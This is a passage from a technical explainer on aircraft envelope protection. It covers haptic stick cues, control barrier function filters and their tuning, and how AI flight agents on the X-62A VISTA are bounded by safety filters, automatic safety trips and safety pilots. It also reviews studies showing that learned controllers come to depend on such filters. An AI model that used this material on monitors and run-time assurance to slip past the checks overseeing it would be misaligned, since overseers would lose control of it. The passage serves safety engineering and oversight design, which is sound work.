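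To make the direction of a cue clearer, Van Baelen then measured the weakest vibrations whose direction people could identify. A sawtooth shape, which pushes harder one way than the other, worked best. The third pilot experiment used only these vibrations, and had 24 pilots with private or light aircraft licences fly a demanding profile that included windshear. On average, the vibrations again made no significant difference. But the 12 pilots who started with them improved faster than the 12 who started without them, and did not get worse when the vibrations stopped.

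In the fourth experiment, another 24 private pilots flew the same scenarios, 12 with guidance (a moving neutral point and added stiffness) and 12 without any feedback. The pilots with guidance kept larger safety margins from the first use, but their margins shrank when the guidance was removed. Comparing the pilots without feedback to the earlier groups supported the findings that pilots learn faster with vibrations and benefit immediately from guidance.

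A plausible explanation is that pilots with vibrations learned where the limits were because they had to find the correction themselves, whereas the moving stick gave the other pilots part of the correction. Research on cars has found similar after-effects when drivers lose steering guidance. But the simulator results come from small groups of private pilots. Airline pilots with thousands of hours may have less to learn from a vibrating stick and may depend less on a moving one.

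Van Baelen recommends vibrations for training simulators and guidance for real flight, as long as the guidance is always available. This is hard to guarantee because the cues depend on sensors and computers that can fail. The Delft design still provides its cues in alternate law, so after some failures they could remain when the hard limits are gone. After other failures, a pilot used to guidance would lose it at the same moment as the protection.

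### Why the margins are hard to interpret

One of the propositions that accompany the thesis concerns a conflict in this kind of research. An experimenter wants pilots to approach the limit, to see how they behave there, but also to stay away from it, to show that the design works.

Icing avoids this by bringing the limit closer to the aircraft, and windshear by pushing the aircraft towards the limit. But windshear is a poor test if success is measured by how much margin the pilot keeps. The escape procedure requires nearly all of the aircraft's performance, so a pilot who gets close to the maximum angle of attack may have flown it better than one who stayed well clear. Airbus-style protection also stops every pilot at about the same angle, so there is less for stick feedback to improve.

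The null results therefore don't show that the cues are useless. The pilots' favourable comments are not strong evidence that the cues help, because the pilots could feel which system was the new one.

### Test pilots sent into the limits

In *FAA Fly-By-Wire Research Program*, an FAA-sponsored study, Lotterio, McMahon and colleagues (2016) asked test pilots to fly into the limits deliberately. They used a fixed simulator built by Calspan, with a sidestick whose feel they could vary. Five test pilots took part in the wider study. Four of them graded a hard limit on angle of attack and three graded hard limits on speed, using a scale from 1 to 5. Before grading, the pilots raised or lowered the nose or the flight path in small steps until the software stopped them.

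The protection worked well, but the pilots had trouble predicting it. One pilot rated the angle-of-attack limit 5 for effectiveness and 1 for predictability, and described a kick as it took over. Another found it acting at an angle of attack of only 5 degrees and asked, "What is it saving me from?" The pilots repeatedly said they would want to override limits that seemed too cautious. Those with experience of large, highly automated aircraft gave better ratings.

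The pilots also wanted to know more about the system's logic and to see what the system was doing. One asked for a red light to show that the protection was active. The pilot who gave the highest marks still could not work out what would happen after letting go of the stick and trying again.

These marks probably exaggerate how much airline pilots would dislike a hard limit. The display gave little information about the protection, and because the simulator did not move, the pilots had to read the load factor from a gauge. The aircraft also had an unusual control law, in which the stick commanded how fast the flight path changed, and some pilots found it prone to small pitch oscillations even away from the limits. Airbus crews, by contrast, train on their system and know what full back stick will do.

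Lotterio and colleagues separately tested "flat zones", in which the last part of the stick's travel has no effect. This is close to a hard limit that the pilot cannot feel. The flat zones gave some protection, but the pilots disliked losing authority and found the aircraft less predictable. They preferred a stick shaker, which left them in full control, even though it let them exceed the limit by accident.

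The shaker needed careful timing, much as Auto GCAS does. One pilot found it a nuisance when it started at an angle of attack of 8.5 degrees and went back to reading the gauge, but often flew past 9.5 degrees when it started at 9.5 degrees or more. The report recommends starting the shaker 1 degree before the limit.

Two pilots also flew with a stick that became stiffer above a set load factor. Both objected and felt that it was fighting them. Starting the extra stiffness earlier made it more annoying but helped one of them avoid exceeding the load limit. These results partly support the research that Rogers cited against added resistance on a small sidestick.

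The Delft guidance experiment suggests the opposite. The way the force changed may explain the difference. In the Delft experiment, stiffness increased gradually through a buffer zone and the neutral point moved, while Calspan's pilots felt an abrupt change. Lotterio and colleagues suggest that a constant extra force beyond the threshold might work better than a steeper increase.

### Showing how much control is left

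Another approach is to show the pilot how much control remains before the aircraft reaches a limit. Software developed at NASA by Stepanyan and others predicts where loss of control would begin and calculates how far the pilot can still move the controls. Van Baelen describes a version that showed this range on a display and through the stick, by moving its neutral point and reducing its maximum travel. Lombaerts and colleagues report that NASA tested its cues with pilots in the large moving simulator at its Ames centre. Van Baelen calls the results promising.

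A stick that stops at the limit of the remaining control authority would address one of the Calspan pilots' complaints, because all of its travel would have an effect. But if the software miscalculated that limit, a firm stop would keep the pilot from making a correct input.

The Calspan study also has some evidence on displays, though from normal manoeuvres rather than flight at a limit. Its aircraft responded slowly, and a marker on the display showed the flight path the pilot was commanding. When the researchers removed the marker, one pilot's rating of the aircraft worsened from 4 to 7 on a scale where 10 is the worst, while another's worsened only from 2 to 3.

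A stick can also signal that software has changed how the aircraft responds. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a system for aircraft with adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves in flight. NASA flight tests had shown that such controllers can interact badly with the pilot and cause oscillations. The system counters this by adjusting how strongly the aircraft responds to the stick, and it adds a force to the stick so that the pilot can feel when the system is active. Three test pilots each flew it twice in a modified Learjet. Six flights are too few to show whether the cue prevents accidents, though they can show whether pilots notice it.

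### Whether the pilot should be able to overpower the cue

Van Baelen holds that pilots should always be able to overrule haptic feedback, and bases this on Charles Billings's design principles for human-centred automation. The principle is attractive because a motorised stick given false angle-of-attack readings would push the wrong way, and the pilot would have to overpower it.

Pilots can easily overpower the Delft cues. Pulling the stick fully back at the limit takes 72 newtons, or about 16 pounds of force, compared with 80 pounds to overpower the stick pusher on the Q400.

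A pilot who overpowers the cue does not override the protection behind it. At Bilbao, a stick of this kind might have let the pilots feel that the software was opposing them, but they still could not have flared. On Lufthansa 1829, the cue could have been more useful. A stick that was heavy only when pulled would have suggested that a protection was active, and the crew had almost an hour to use that clue. The heavier stick would also have made pulling for that long more tiring.

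A resisting force that any pilot can overcome will not restrain a startled pilot, so it cannot replace a hard limit. The Colgan captain's last pull reached 160 pounds, ten times the force needed to overcome the Delft stick's resistance. This cue may be most useful in alternate law, where the hard limit on angle of attack is gone and a dangerous pull otherwise feels the same as a safe one.

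## Filters that make the smallest correction, and how people respond to them

The Delft stick grows heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but the pilot can still pull through the resistance. A smallest-correction filter also acts gradually, but it changes the command itself, and pulling harder does not defeat it. The gradual onset should startle people less than a sudden takeover. But a filter that corrects gently has to start early, and the F-16 test pilots valued a system that acted late.

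### The filter formula

The designer first defines a safety margin, b, which the computer calculates from the aircraft's current state. It is positive while the aircraft can still avoid the danger and zero at the last moment when it can. The filter then solves this problem many times a second:

minimise (u − u pilot)², subject to db/dt ≥ −γb and u ≤ A

Here u pilot is the acceleration the pilot commands, u is the acceleration the filter passes on, and A is the largest acceleration the aircraft can produce. db/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. In this formula, γ is a constant that the designer chooses, in units of "per second", not a dive angle.

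The inequality lets a large margin shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. With γ at 0.5 per second, a 100 m margin may shrink at up to 50 m/s, but a 10 m margin at only up to 5 m/s. Even at the fastest permitted rate, the margin decays exponentially and never reaches zero. If the aircraft can satisfy the inequality from every safe state, b is a control barrier function.

Suppose an aircraft at height h above a floor is descending at v = 50 m/s and can accelerate upward at up to A = 20 m/s², which the pilot would feel as about 3 g. Height alone is a poor margin, because the aircraft needs v²/(2A), or 62.5 m, to stop descending. A better one is the height left over after the hardest possible recovery:

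b = h − v²/(2A)

The height falls at rate v, and an upward acceleration u reduces v at rate u. The margin therefore changes at −v(1 − u/A), and putting this into the inequality gives:

u ≥ A(1 − γb/v)

If the pilot already commands at least this much, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it raises the command to exactly this value.

With γ at 0.5, the filter begins to act at 162.5 m, where b is 100 m, and the acceleration it requires rises from zero. At 112.5 m and the same speed, it requires 10 m/s². A switching filter does nothing until 62.5 m, then applies the full 20 m/s². In a steady dive, the aircraft takes two seconds to fall the 100 m between the two starting heights, so the gradual filter starts two seconds earlier.

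Starting early also makes the recovery gentler. If the pilot keeps commanding the dive, the filter slows the aircraft before it gets low, and the correction peaks at just under 12 m/s².

### Early and gentle, or late and hard

γ determines how early the filter starts and how hard it has to pull. The table shows the same 50 m/s dive for several values of γ, assuming the pilot keeps commanding a steady descent and the aircraft responds instantly.

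| γ, per second | Height at which the filter starts | Lead over the switching filter | Strongest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 262.5 m | 4 s | 7 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 162.5 m | 2 s | 12 m/s² |
| 1 | 112.5 m | 1 s | 16 m/s² |
| 2 | 87.5 m | 0.5 s | 19 m/s² |
| Switching filter | 62.5 m | None | 20 m/s² |

In a steady dive, the lead is 1/γ seconds at any speed. A pilot who planned to pull up hard at 120 m would have been safe without help, but with γ at 0.5 the filter interferes more than 40 m higher, which is a nuisance activation. To meet the F-16's 1.5-second criterion, γ would have to be at least 0.67. That criterion may be too strict for a gradual filter, though, because it came from tests of hard recoveries, and a gradual filter's first correction is barely noticeable.

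Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, argue that a weak correction can be a nuisance because pilots may think it unnecessary, knowing they could have pulled up later and harder. They therefore tuned a barrier filter for a simulated F-16 to act at the last moment and at full strength, adjusting it for speed, pitch and bank. It recovered from 849 of 850 random dives over flat ground, and the lowest point averaged 100 m, the buffer they had set. But a filter tuned this way behaves much like a switching filter. No pilots flew it, so the case for late, hard corrections still rests on the earlier F-16 research.

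### A comparison in a racing simulator

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of filter on 83 people in a driving simulator. Most had driven a car but never raced. They drove a racing car around the Silverstone circuit against a slower opponent, first for five minutes without help. For the next ten minutes, 29 had a smallest-correction filter, 29 had a switching filter and 25 had no filter. The researchers told all of them only that they might receive help from an AI. Everyone then drove another five minutes without help.

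Both filters used the same neural network to estimate the safety margin, which is how close the car would come to leaving the track or hitting the opponent if it were driven as well as possible to avoid both. The network had trained in the simulator for three weeks. Because the filters shared this estimate, the comparison separates how they intervened from how well they detected danger. Arrows on the screen showed drivers the direction and size of each correction.

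The table shows how the smallest-correction filter compared with the alternatives during the ten-minute session.

| Measure | Against the switching filter | Against no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute, of both kinds | No significant difference | Fewer |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of being in control | Stronger | No significant difference |
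| Feeling of smoothness | Stronger | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in the assistant | No significant difference | Higher |

The smallest-correction filter almost eliminated failures. It intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter, but its average change to the controls was smaller: 0.184 rather than 0.305, on a scale where moving one control from one end of its travel to the other counts as 2. The drivers felt more in control with the smallest-correction filter even though it intervened more often, which suggests that the size of corrections matters more to people than their frequency.

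Some of the other results are weaker. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not reduce people's sense of control compared with having no filter. But the drivers without a filter gave the highest ratings, and a study with groups of 25 and 29 could easily miss a moderate reduction. The finding of higher trust also rests partly on a comparison with drivers who had no filter and so were rating an assistant that did not exist. Drivers found the switching filter less predictable than no filter, but their answers to the two questions behind that rating were barely consistent.

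Participants may also have come to rely too much on the filters. Both groups that had used one recorded slower laps after the filters were removed, while the group without a filter kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, but they resemble the after-effect of stick guidance found at Delft.

### How far the driving result carries to flight

The study compared a gradual filter with an unusually rough switching filter. The switching filter's fallback was a neural network that the researchers had not trained to drive smoothly. The filter also returned control as soon as the margin was positive again, so control could pass back and forth abruptly. Drivers' dislike of this filter doesn't show that pilots would prefer a gradual filter to Auto GCAS, which completes one familiar manoeuvre.

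How often a filter intervenes also matters. The filter corrected the drivers for a fifth to a third of the session, whereas few F-16 pilots ever experience an activation. Smoothness is very important in a system that intervenes every few seconds, but when a system acts once in a career, pilots may care more that it doesn't interfere before then.

The study is also weak evidence about early corrections. Its filter let the learned margin shrink by up to 30% in each control step, and the control loop ran 30 times a second. In the descent example, that would correspond very roughly to a γ of 10 per second and a lead of a tenth of a second. Both filters therefore acted late, and they differed mainly in how much of the driver's command they kept.

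The simulator did not move, and a driver who crashed only had to restart. An aeroplane also has to keep flying, so it cannot brake to a stop as a car can. The drivers' dislike of corrections that ignore their own input probably does carry over to pilots. The Calspan test pilots, who were far more experienced, also objected to abrupt changes at a limit.

An average may also hide disagreement between people. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), people steered a robot arm with several kinds of assistance. They split between those who preferred no assistance and those who preferred assistance with a barrier filter.

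### A barrier filter with a pilot aboard

As far as its developers know, a barrier filter first flew on a full-size aeroplane in September 2024, at Edwards Air Force Base, on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Earlier work on aeroplanes, such as *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), was done only in simulation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests of the filter over five flights in which a pilot tried to break the limits.

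The filter did not solve the optimisation problem. It mixed the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βb)

The margin b is now the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it flew the backup from that moment. λ rises from near 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has control, and β determines how quickly control shifts between them. This requires much less computation, because the computer only has to predict the backup's path, not how every possible command would change the margin. The racing filter used a similar shortcut. It tried 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the fallback's, and chose the safe one closest to the driver's.

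The VISTA mixture can weaken a command that is already safe. If λ is 0.5 and the pilot pulls 3 g to climb away from the floor while the backup commands 1 g, the aircraft gets 2 g. The optimisation would pass the 3 g unchanged. In the flight tests the effect was brief because λ dropped quickly once the aircraft moved away from the limit.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It also stayed inside a geofence, an invisible boundary in the airspace, while the pilot repeatedly rolled towards it. The load factor exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. For this limit, the filter just capped the pilot's command, and the aircraft overshot the cap because its actuators were more complicated than those in the model.

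A gradual filter can still give a rough ride when the pilot keeps pushing toward a limit. When Singletary and colleagues' pilot kept trying to descend at the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down for most of a minute as the filter rapidly took authority and gave it back. They could have damped this motion by letting the backup take over more fully, but they chose to leave the pilot more authority near the limit. The filter also became active well before the floor, which they consider a weakness. Altunkaya and Özkol found similar rapid changes in the filter's commands when their simulated pilot kept diving.

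In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly because the filter had no limit on pitch or angle of attack. Enforcing one limit can push an aircraft towards another that the designers left out. Altunkaya and Özkol added a second filter that restricts the ground-avoidance commands to a safe angle of attack and load factor. This protects the wing, but if clearing a hill requires a higher load factor than the second filter permits, it will block the pull-up. Rogers objected to the same choice in the Airbus design.

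The published flight results include recordings of commands and aircraft motion but no pilot ratings. They are good evidence that the filter can hold its limits when a pilot tries to exceed them, but not that pilots would accept it in service. Singletary also heads a company that develops such filters.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that b never reaches zero applies only if the aircraft starts in a safe state. The one dive that Altunkaya and Özkol's filter failed to stop began at 1,120 m, at 330 m/s, with the nose 65 degrees down and the aircraft banked past 90 degrees. A 9 g pull-up from that dive takes about 770 m of altitude. The aircraft was descending at about 300 m/s, so it had little more than a second to roll upright and build up to 9 g, and probably no filter could have saved it.

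The aircraft must also be able to deliver the acceleration in the formula, which ice, extra weight or low speed can reduce. If the aircraft in the descent example can manage only 15 m/s² instead of 20, it needs 83 m to stop, so a switching filter that waits until 62.5 m would let it pass through the floor at 25 m/s. A delay of 0.3 seconds before a full 20 m/s² recovery takes effect would let it pass through almost as fast. The gradual filter with γ at 0.5 would still stop the weaker aircraft in this dive, because its correction never exceeds 12 m/s². Starting early therefore gives some protection against errors in the model, as well as a smoother ride.

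The models behind these filters leave a lot out. The one on VISTA treated the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack and ignored the wind. The margin also depends on measured height and speed, so false data, which occurred on Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, would void the guarantee. The racing filter has no proven guarantee because its margin is a neural network's estimate, and its near-zero failure rate comes from tests of one car on one track.

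The aircraft may handle worse even when the filter keeps it within its limits. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, point out that engineers tune a flight control law so that the aircraft settles quickly and tolerates errors in the model. A filter that alters the law's output changes that behaviour whenever it is active. If the law also adds up past errors, it may keep building a larger command while the filter blocks it, and the aircraft may then lurch when the filter stops intervening.

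Autenrieb and colleagues instead filter the request that goes into the control law, such as the angle of attack to aim for, and leave the law unchanged. Airbus's protection works similarly, since full back stick requests the maximum permitted angle. Capping the request alone is not enough, because the aircraft can overshoot while it responds, as VISTA did at 4 g. Their filter therefore uses a model of how the aircraft and its control law respond together. They tested it only in simulation, on a missile flying at more than twice the speed of sound.

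Designers can also allow for errors by requiring the inequality to hold in the worst case they consider plausible. In the descent example, this could mean calculating b with an A of 15 m/s² instead of 20. The filter would then keep even the weaker aircraft above the floor, but it would start intervening at about 183 m instead of 162.5 m, and pilots of healthy aircraft would get more nuisance activations.

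## AI flight controllers under a safety filter and a safety pilot

A human pilot tested a barrier filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in 2024. The aircraft has also flown under AI control since December 2022. Unlike a human pilot, an AI controller does not startle, resent correction or worry about its reputation. But it can learn to depend on a filter, and a human safety pilot still has to sit in the cockpit and decide when to take over.

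### From simulated opponents to live ones

The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base has used the two-seat aircraft to evaluate flight control designs for more than two decades. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes the first flights of AI agents, programs that observe the situation and choose the aircraft's commands. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and DARPA's agents fought simulated opponents at close range.

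By September 2023, an AI agent was dogfighting a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Officials declined to disclose how often the AI won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

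The programme has since moved to other combat tasks. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes an agent for dodging missiles. In April 2026 the school ran two test programmes in parallel. In one of them, HAVE HEAT, an agent used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

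Earlier tests had typically fed the software simulated sensor data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* points out that live data is noisy and incomplete. An agent can therefore now make mistakes because of poor sensor data as well as flaws in what it has learned.

The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside company's agent on the aircraft. It also tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In August 2026 the school was preparing the aircraft for a radar, more computing power and modern data links.

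### Between the AI's command and the control surfaces

An agent on the X-62A does not move the control surfaces directly. Its commands pass through several layers:

1. The agent requests a manoeuvre. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, which used a simulation of the X-62A, a neural network commanded the throttle, roll rate and load factor.
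2. If the aircraft carries a safety filter, the filter checks the request and may change it.
3. A Lockheed Martin module called SACS translates the result. In the barrier filter tests, according to Singletary and colleagues, it turned load factor into a pitch rate and passed the roll rate on unchanged.
4. Lower layers of the flight control system calculate the movements of the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

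The Air Current reports that a separate system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This makes it a switching filter, but one that doesn't return control to the AI.

Engineers proved the safety trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged when they added AI. Their limits are tighter than the F-16's own, which leaves the safety pilot some room to recover. The team could change so much software so quickly because an agent that flew badly would trip the system. Engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours.

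The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI with a switch at any time. According to Kohler, they never used it during the dogfights, and Defense News reports that they never had to take over flying. Neither account gives the number of automatic trips, so the absence of takeovers doesn't show that the agents stayed within their limits unaided.

The published X-62A flights also tested the main parts separately. AI agents flew under the safety trips, and a human flew under the barrier filter. A neural network flew under a barrier filter only in simulation. The HAVE HOLIDAYS safety rules may have brought the two together in flight, but the announcement gives no results.

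### Who sees the filter and who controls it

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical flight test that combines an AI controller, a safety filter and a safety pilot. A neural network flies an X-62A or a Learjet into formation behind a human-piloted aircraft. The filter makes the smallest corrections needed to prevent collisions and keep the AI-controlled aircraft inside a geofence. Safety trips, the safety pilot and a test engineer provide further protection.

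The analysts look for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. They list each signal that one part of the system sends to another, then ask what would happen if that signal were wrong for the situation, missing, early, late, too long or too short.

The safety pilot and the engineer see whether the filter is on, off, intervening or faulty. They also see the network's status and an explanation of its plan. Either can switch the filter off, adjust its tolerance for risk or change the geofence. The test conductor on the ground and the pilot of the lead aircraft can stop the test but cannot directly control the filter.

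The network cannot adjust the filter or switch it off. It also gets no signal when the filter intervenes, so it can detect a correction only from the aircraft's movement. Airbus pilots are in a similar position because their sidestick feels the same whether or not a limit is active.

The table shows some of the unsafe interactions that the analysis identified.

| Interaction | Danger | Proposed safeguard |
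|---|---|---|
| The crew switches the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close or outside the geofence | The filter may find no safe command | The interface checks first and warns the crew |
| The filter's correction breaks a safety-trip limit | The test ends, and the aircraft or pilot may come to harm | Design the filter to work within those limits |
| The filter steers through the lead aircraft's jet wash | Loss of control | The safety pilot watches for it |
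| A display wrongly shows who has control | The pilot may not realise that he or she has to fly | Correct the display or follow a contingency plan |
| The sensors give a wrong position | The network and the filter both act on it | The filter checks its data, and the pilot looks outside |
| The crew enters the wrong geofence | The filter enforces the wrong boundary | Check the entry before the filter receives it |

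Many of these safeguards ultimately rely on the safety pilot, who also gets control by default if the filter stops sending commands or the safety-trip monitor fails. This is reasonable in a test flown in daylight and good visibility, but it makes one person the backup for several systems.

The analysis identifies what could go wrong but does not estimate how likely it is. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe the requirements as early-stage, and many only call for a contingency plan that has yet to be written.

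In a July 2023 test, the Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large drone, under the control of learned agents. Bowers and Thomas had analysed the test beforehand with the same method, assuming that the AI could do anything at any time, and found similar problems (*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, 2024).

The drone's command limiters were too simple. They capped the size of each command but did not check combinations. For example, idle thrust and a hard pull might each be acceptable, but together they can make an aircraft lose speed dangerously. The limiters also ignored earlier commands, so an agent could have rolled the drone left and right in growing swings without any single command being too large.

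Bowers and Thomas also found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed when "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. They recommended an unambiguous indication. Air France 447 showed how dangerous it can be for a crew to misunderstand the state of the automation, and a remote pilot has fewer cues because they cannot feel the aircraft move.

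### How a controller learns to lean on a filter

Many AI flight controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in simulation and comes to favour those that earn more reward. A safety filter can stop the agent from learning from its mistakes. In the 50 m/s descent used earlier to explain barrier filters, with γ at 0.5, the filter requires an upward acceleration of at least 10 m/s² at a height of 112.5 m. If the agent commands 0, 5 or 9 m/s², the filter raises the command to 10. The aircraft moves the same way each time, so a reward based on its motion cannot teach the agent which command was best. An agent that has settled on 0 will therefore fly safely only while the filter is in place.

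*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) trained 880 agents in 88 configurations and found that some came to depend on the safety filter. Penalties, including those linked to the filter's interventions, worked best for training safe agents. Reward design generally mattered more than keeping the agent safe during training.

An AI controller can depend heavily on its safety filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports an experiment in which three simulated vehicles had to reach their goals without hitting each other or four obstacles. After the filter was removed, agents trained with one common learning method collided in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for agents trained with a method that stays closer to the actions in its training data.

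The second method looked fairly safe until the researchers put 16 vehicles in the same simulation without retraining the agents. Both kinds of agent then collided in every episode. The filter had prevented crowded near-collisions during training, so the agents had none to learn from. Airline pilots who have never practised a high-altitude stall have a similar gap in their experience.

To fix this, the researchers trained the agents to imitate the filtered commands as well as to earn reward. No agent then collided in the original setting, and the collision rate in the crowded 16-vehicle test fell to between 2% and 13%. Giving more weight to reward raised the share of goals reached from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%, but caused more collisions in the crowded test.

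Other researchers keep the filter on permanently and teach the agent to work with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained and competed with the same filter and learned strategies that avoided unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains agents through a filter, with no safety penalty in the task reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering during training need not prevent an agent from reaching the best possible performance within the safety limits.

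These results are consistent with the failures if it matters how much a correction sets the agent back. An agent has a reason to avoid interventions only if they hinder its progress on the task. This may also be why a type of switching filter produced the most consistently independent agents in the 2022 study, since a complete takeover usually disrupts the task more than a small correction.

A network's dependence on a safety filter is acceptable only if the filter is always there and always works the same way. In the hypothetical flight test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues named Have Leash, the crew could switch the filter off or change its settings, so the researchers planned to compare networks trained with and without a filter.

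A controller that depends on the filter also makes the filter's activity harder to interpret. In one variant tested in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety system intervened on 80.6% of the steps in a pendulum-balancing task, so the backup was doing most of the controlling. On an aircraft, a safety pilot might see smooth flight and credit the AI for it. None of these training experiments used a full-size aircraft, but on any vehicle the filter removes information that the agent needs to learn from.

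### Verifying the filter instead of the AI

Testing a neural network in every situation it might meet is impractical. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. As an alternative, the industry standard ASTM F3269 sets out methods for safely bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", such as neural networks.

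Hobbs and Li describe the 2021 edition and its 2017 predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. In the general design they present, the filter has to be a white box, meaning that engineers fully understand its inner workings, but the complex function can remain a black box that they know only by its inputs and outputs.

This approach saves a lot of work because engineers do not have to verify the filter again each time they change the controller, as Hobbs and colleagues explain in their tutorial on run-time assurance. But a controller trained with a filter may depend on that filter, so if engineers later change the filter's limits, they may have to retrain and retest the controller. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that even with a filter, engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

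The X-62A's safety trips can stabilise the aircraft and leave the rest of the recovery to a safety pilot who can see out of the window. An unmanned aircraft in service has no safety pilot aboard, so it needs either a remote pilot with good information or an automatic system that can complete the recovery.

### Judging the controller and the filter at once

A safety pilot has to recognise when the AI is flying badly and whether the automatic protection is dealing with it. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in the dogfighting programme, told The Air Current that after a safety trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second". The aircraft still seems to be getting into trouble at first, then slowly recovers.

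A pilot who intervenes in that moment may disrupt a working recovery, as the Colgan Air captain did when he pulled against the stick pusher, but one who waits may be relying on a protection that has failed, as the XL Airways crew did. Gray knew the system well enough to be patient, but a less experienced safety pilot might not know how long a normal recovery takes.

The safety pilot may also have too little time to judge. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed of the dogfighting aircraft, they covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, less than the 2 seconds an alert pilot needs to respond to a ground warning. A safety pilot who waited until the aircraft were that close would probably have been too late, and so had to judge earlier in the pass what the AI would do.

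Taking over too early is also a problem, because it ends the test and loses data. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore want a briefing on the limits of the filter and the safety trips before every test. Knowing those limits is less useful for predicting how the AI itself will fail. Hobbs and Li warn that AI can fail suddenly and in unusual ways, so a pilot's experience of human mistakes may not help much.

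### Trust during tests of an optionally piloted aircraft

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied how trust changed during a flight. The Canadian company Ribbit fitted a small two-seat aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot could switch it off and fly by hand. The study drew on about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023.

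Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from their own tests. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. When the required trust exceeded their actual trust, a human intervened.

| Phase | Trust needed to continue | What the crew did or felt |
|---|---|---|
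| Taxi | Very low | The pilot sometimes took over because the software drove too gently |
| Take-off | Rising | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Lower and steady | Trust grew as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
| Landing | Highest | The crew demanded more precise flying close to the ground |

The level of trust pilots needed changed with the risk, even when the software performed just as well. Just after take-off, a sudden nose-down movement reduced their trust even if it was safe. During tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, they tolerated larger movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

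The pilot's hand on the switch is good evidence of caution because cameras recorded it at the time. The trust curves are much weaker evidence, because five people who had worked on the tests drew them afterwards, partly by looking at when they had switched the software off. The curves therefore cannot independently show that low trust caused those interventions.

The taxi result also shows why takeovers are a poor measure of trust, since pilots may take over from software they consider perfectly safe. Conversely, the X-62A's safety pilots may have let the AI continue because they trusted the safety trips, whatever they thought of the AI. Kohler reports that they never used the switch in the dogfights but gives no measure of their trust in either system. Asking safety pilots to rate the AI and the safety trips separately, during or just after each flight, would help distinguish trust in one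 from trust in the other.

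## Incapacitated and hostile pilots: Emergency Autoland and flydubai 1073

A safety pilot with a hand over the disengage switch is useful only while conscious and intending to land safely. A pilot who passes out alone at 25,000 feet cannot use an override, and one who intends to crash can use it to turn off any system that would prevent the crash.

### Landing when the pilot does not respond

Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes complete control of a small aircraft and lands it. The FAA first approved it in 2020, and Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights* reports that over 2,000 aircraft have it. These aircraft have conventional controls, which the system moves using the autopilot's motors.

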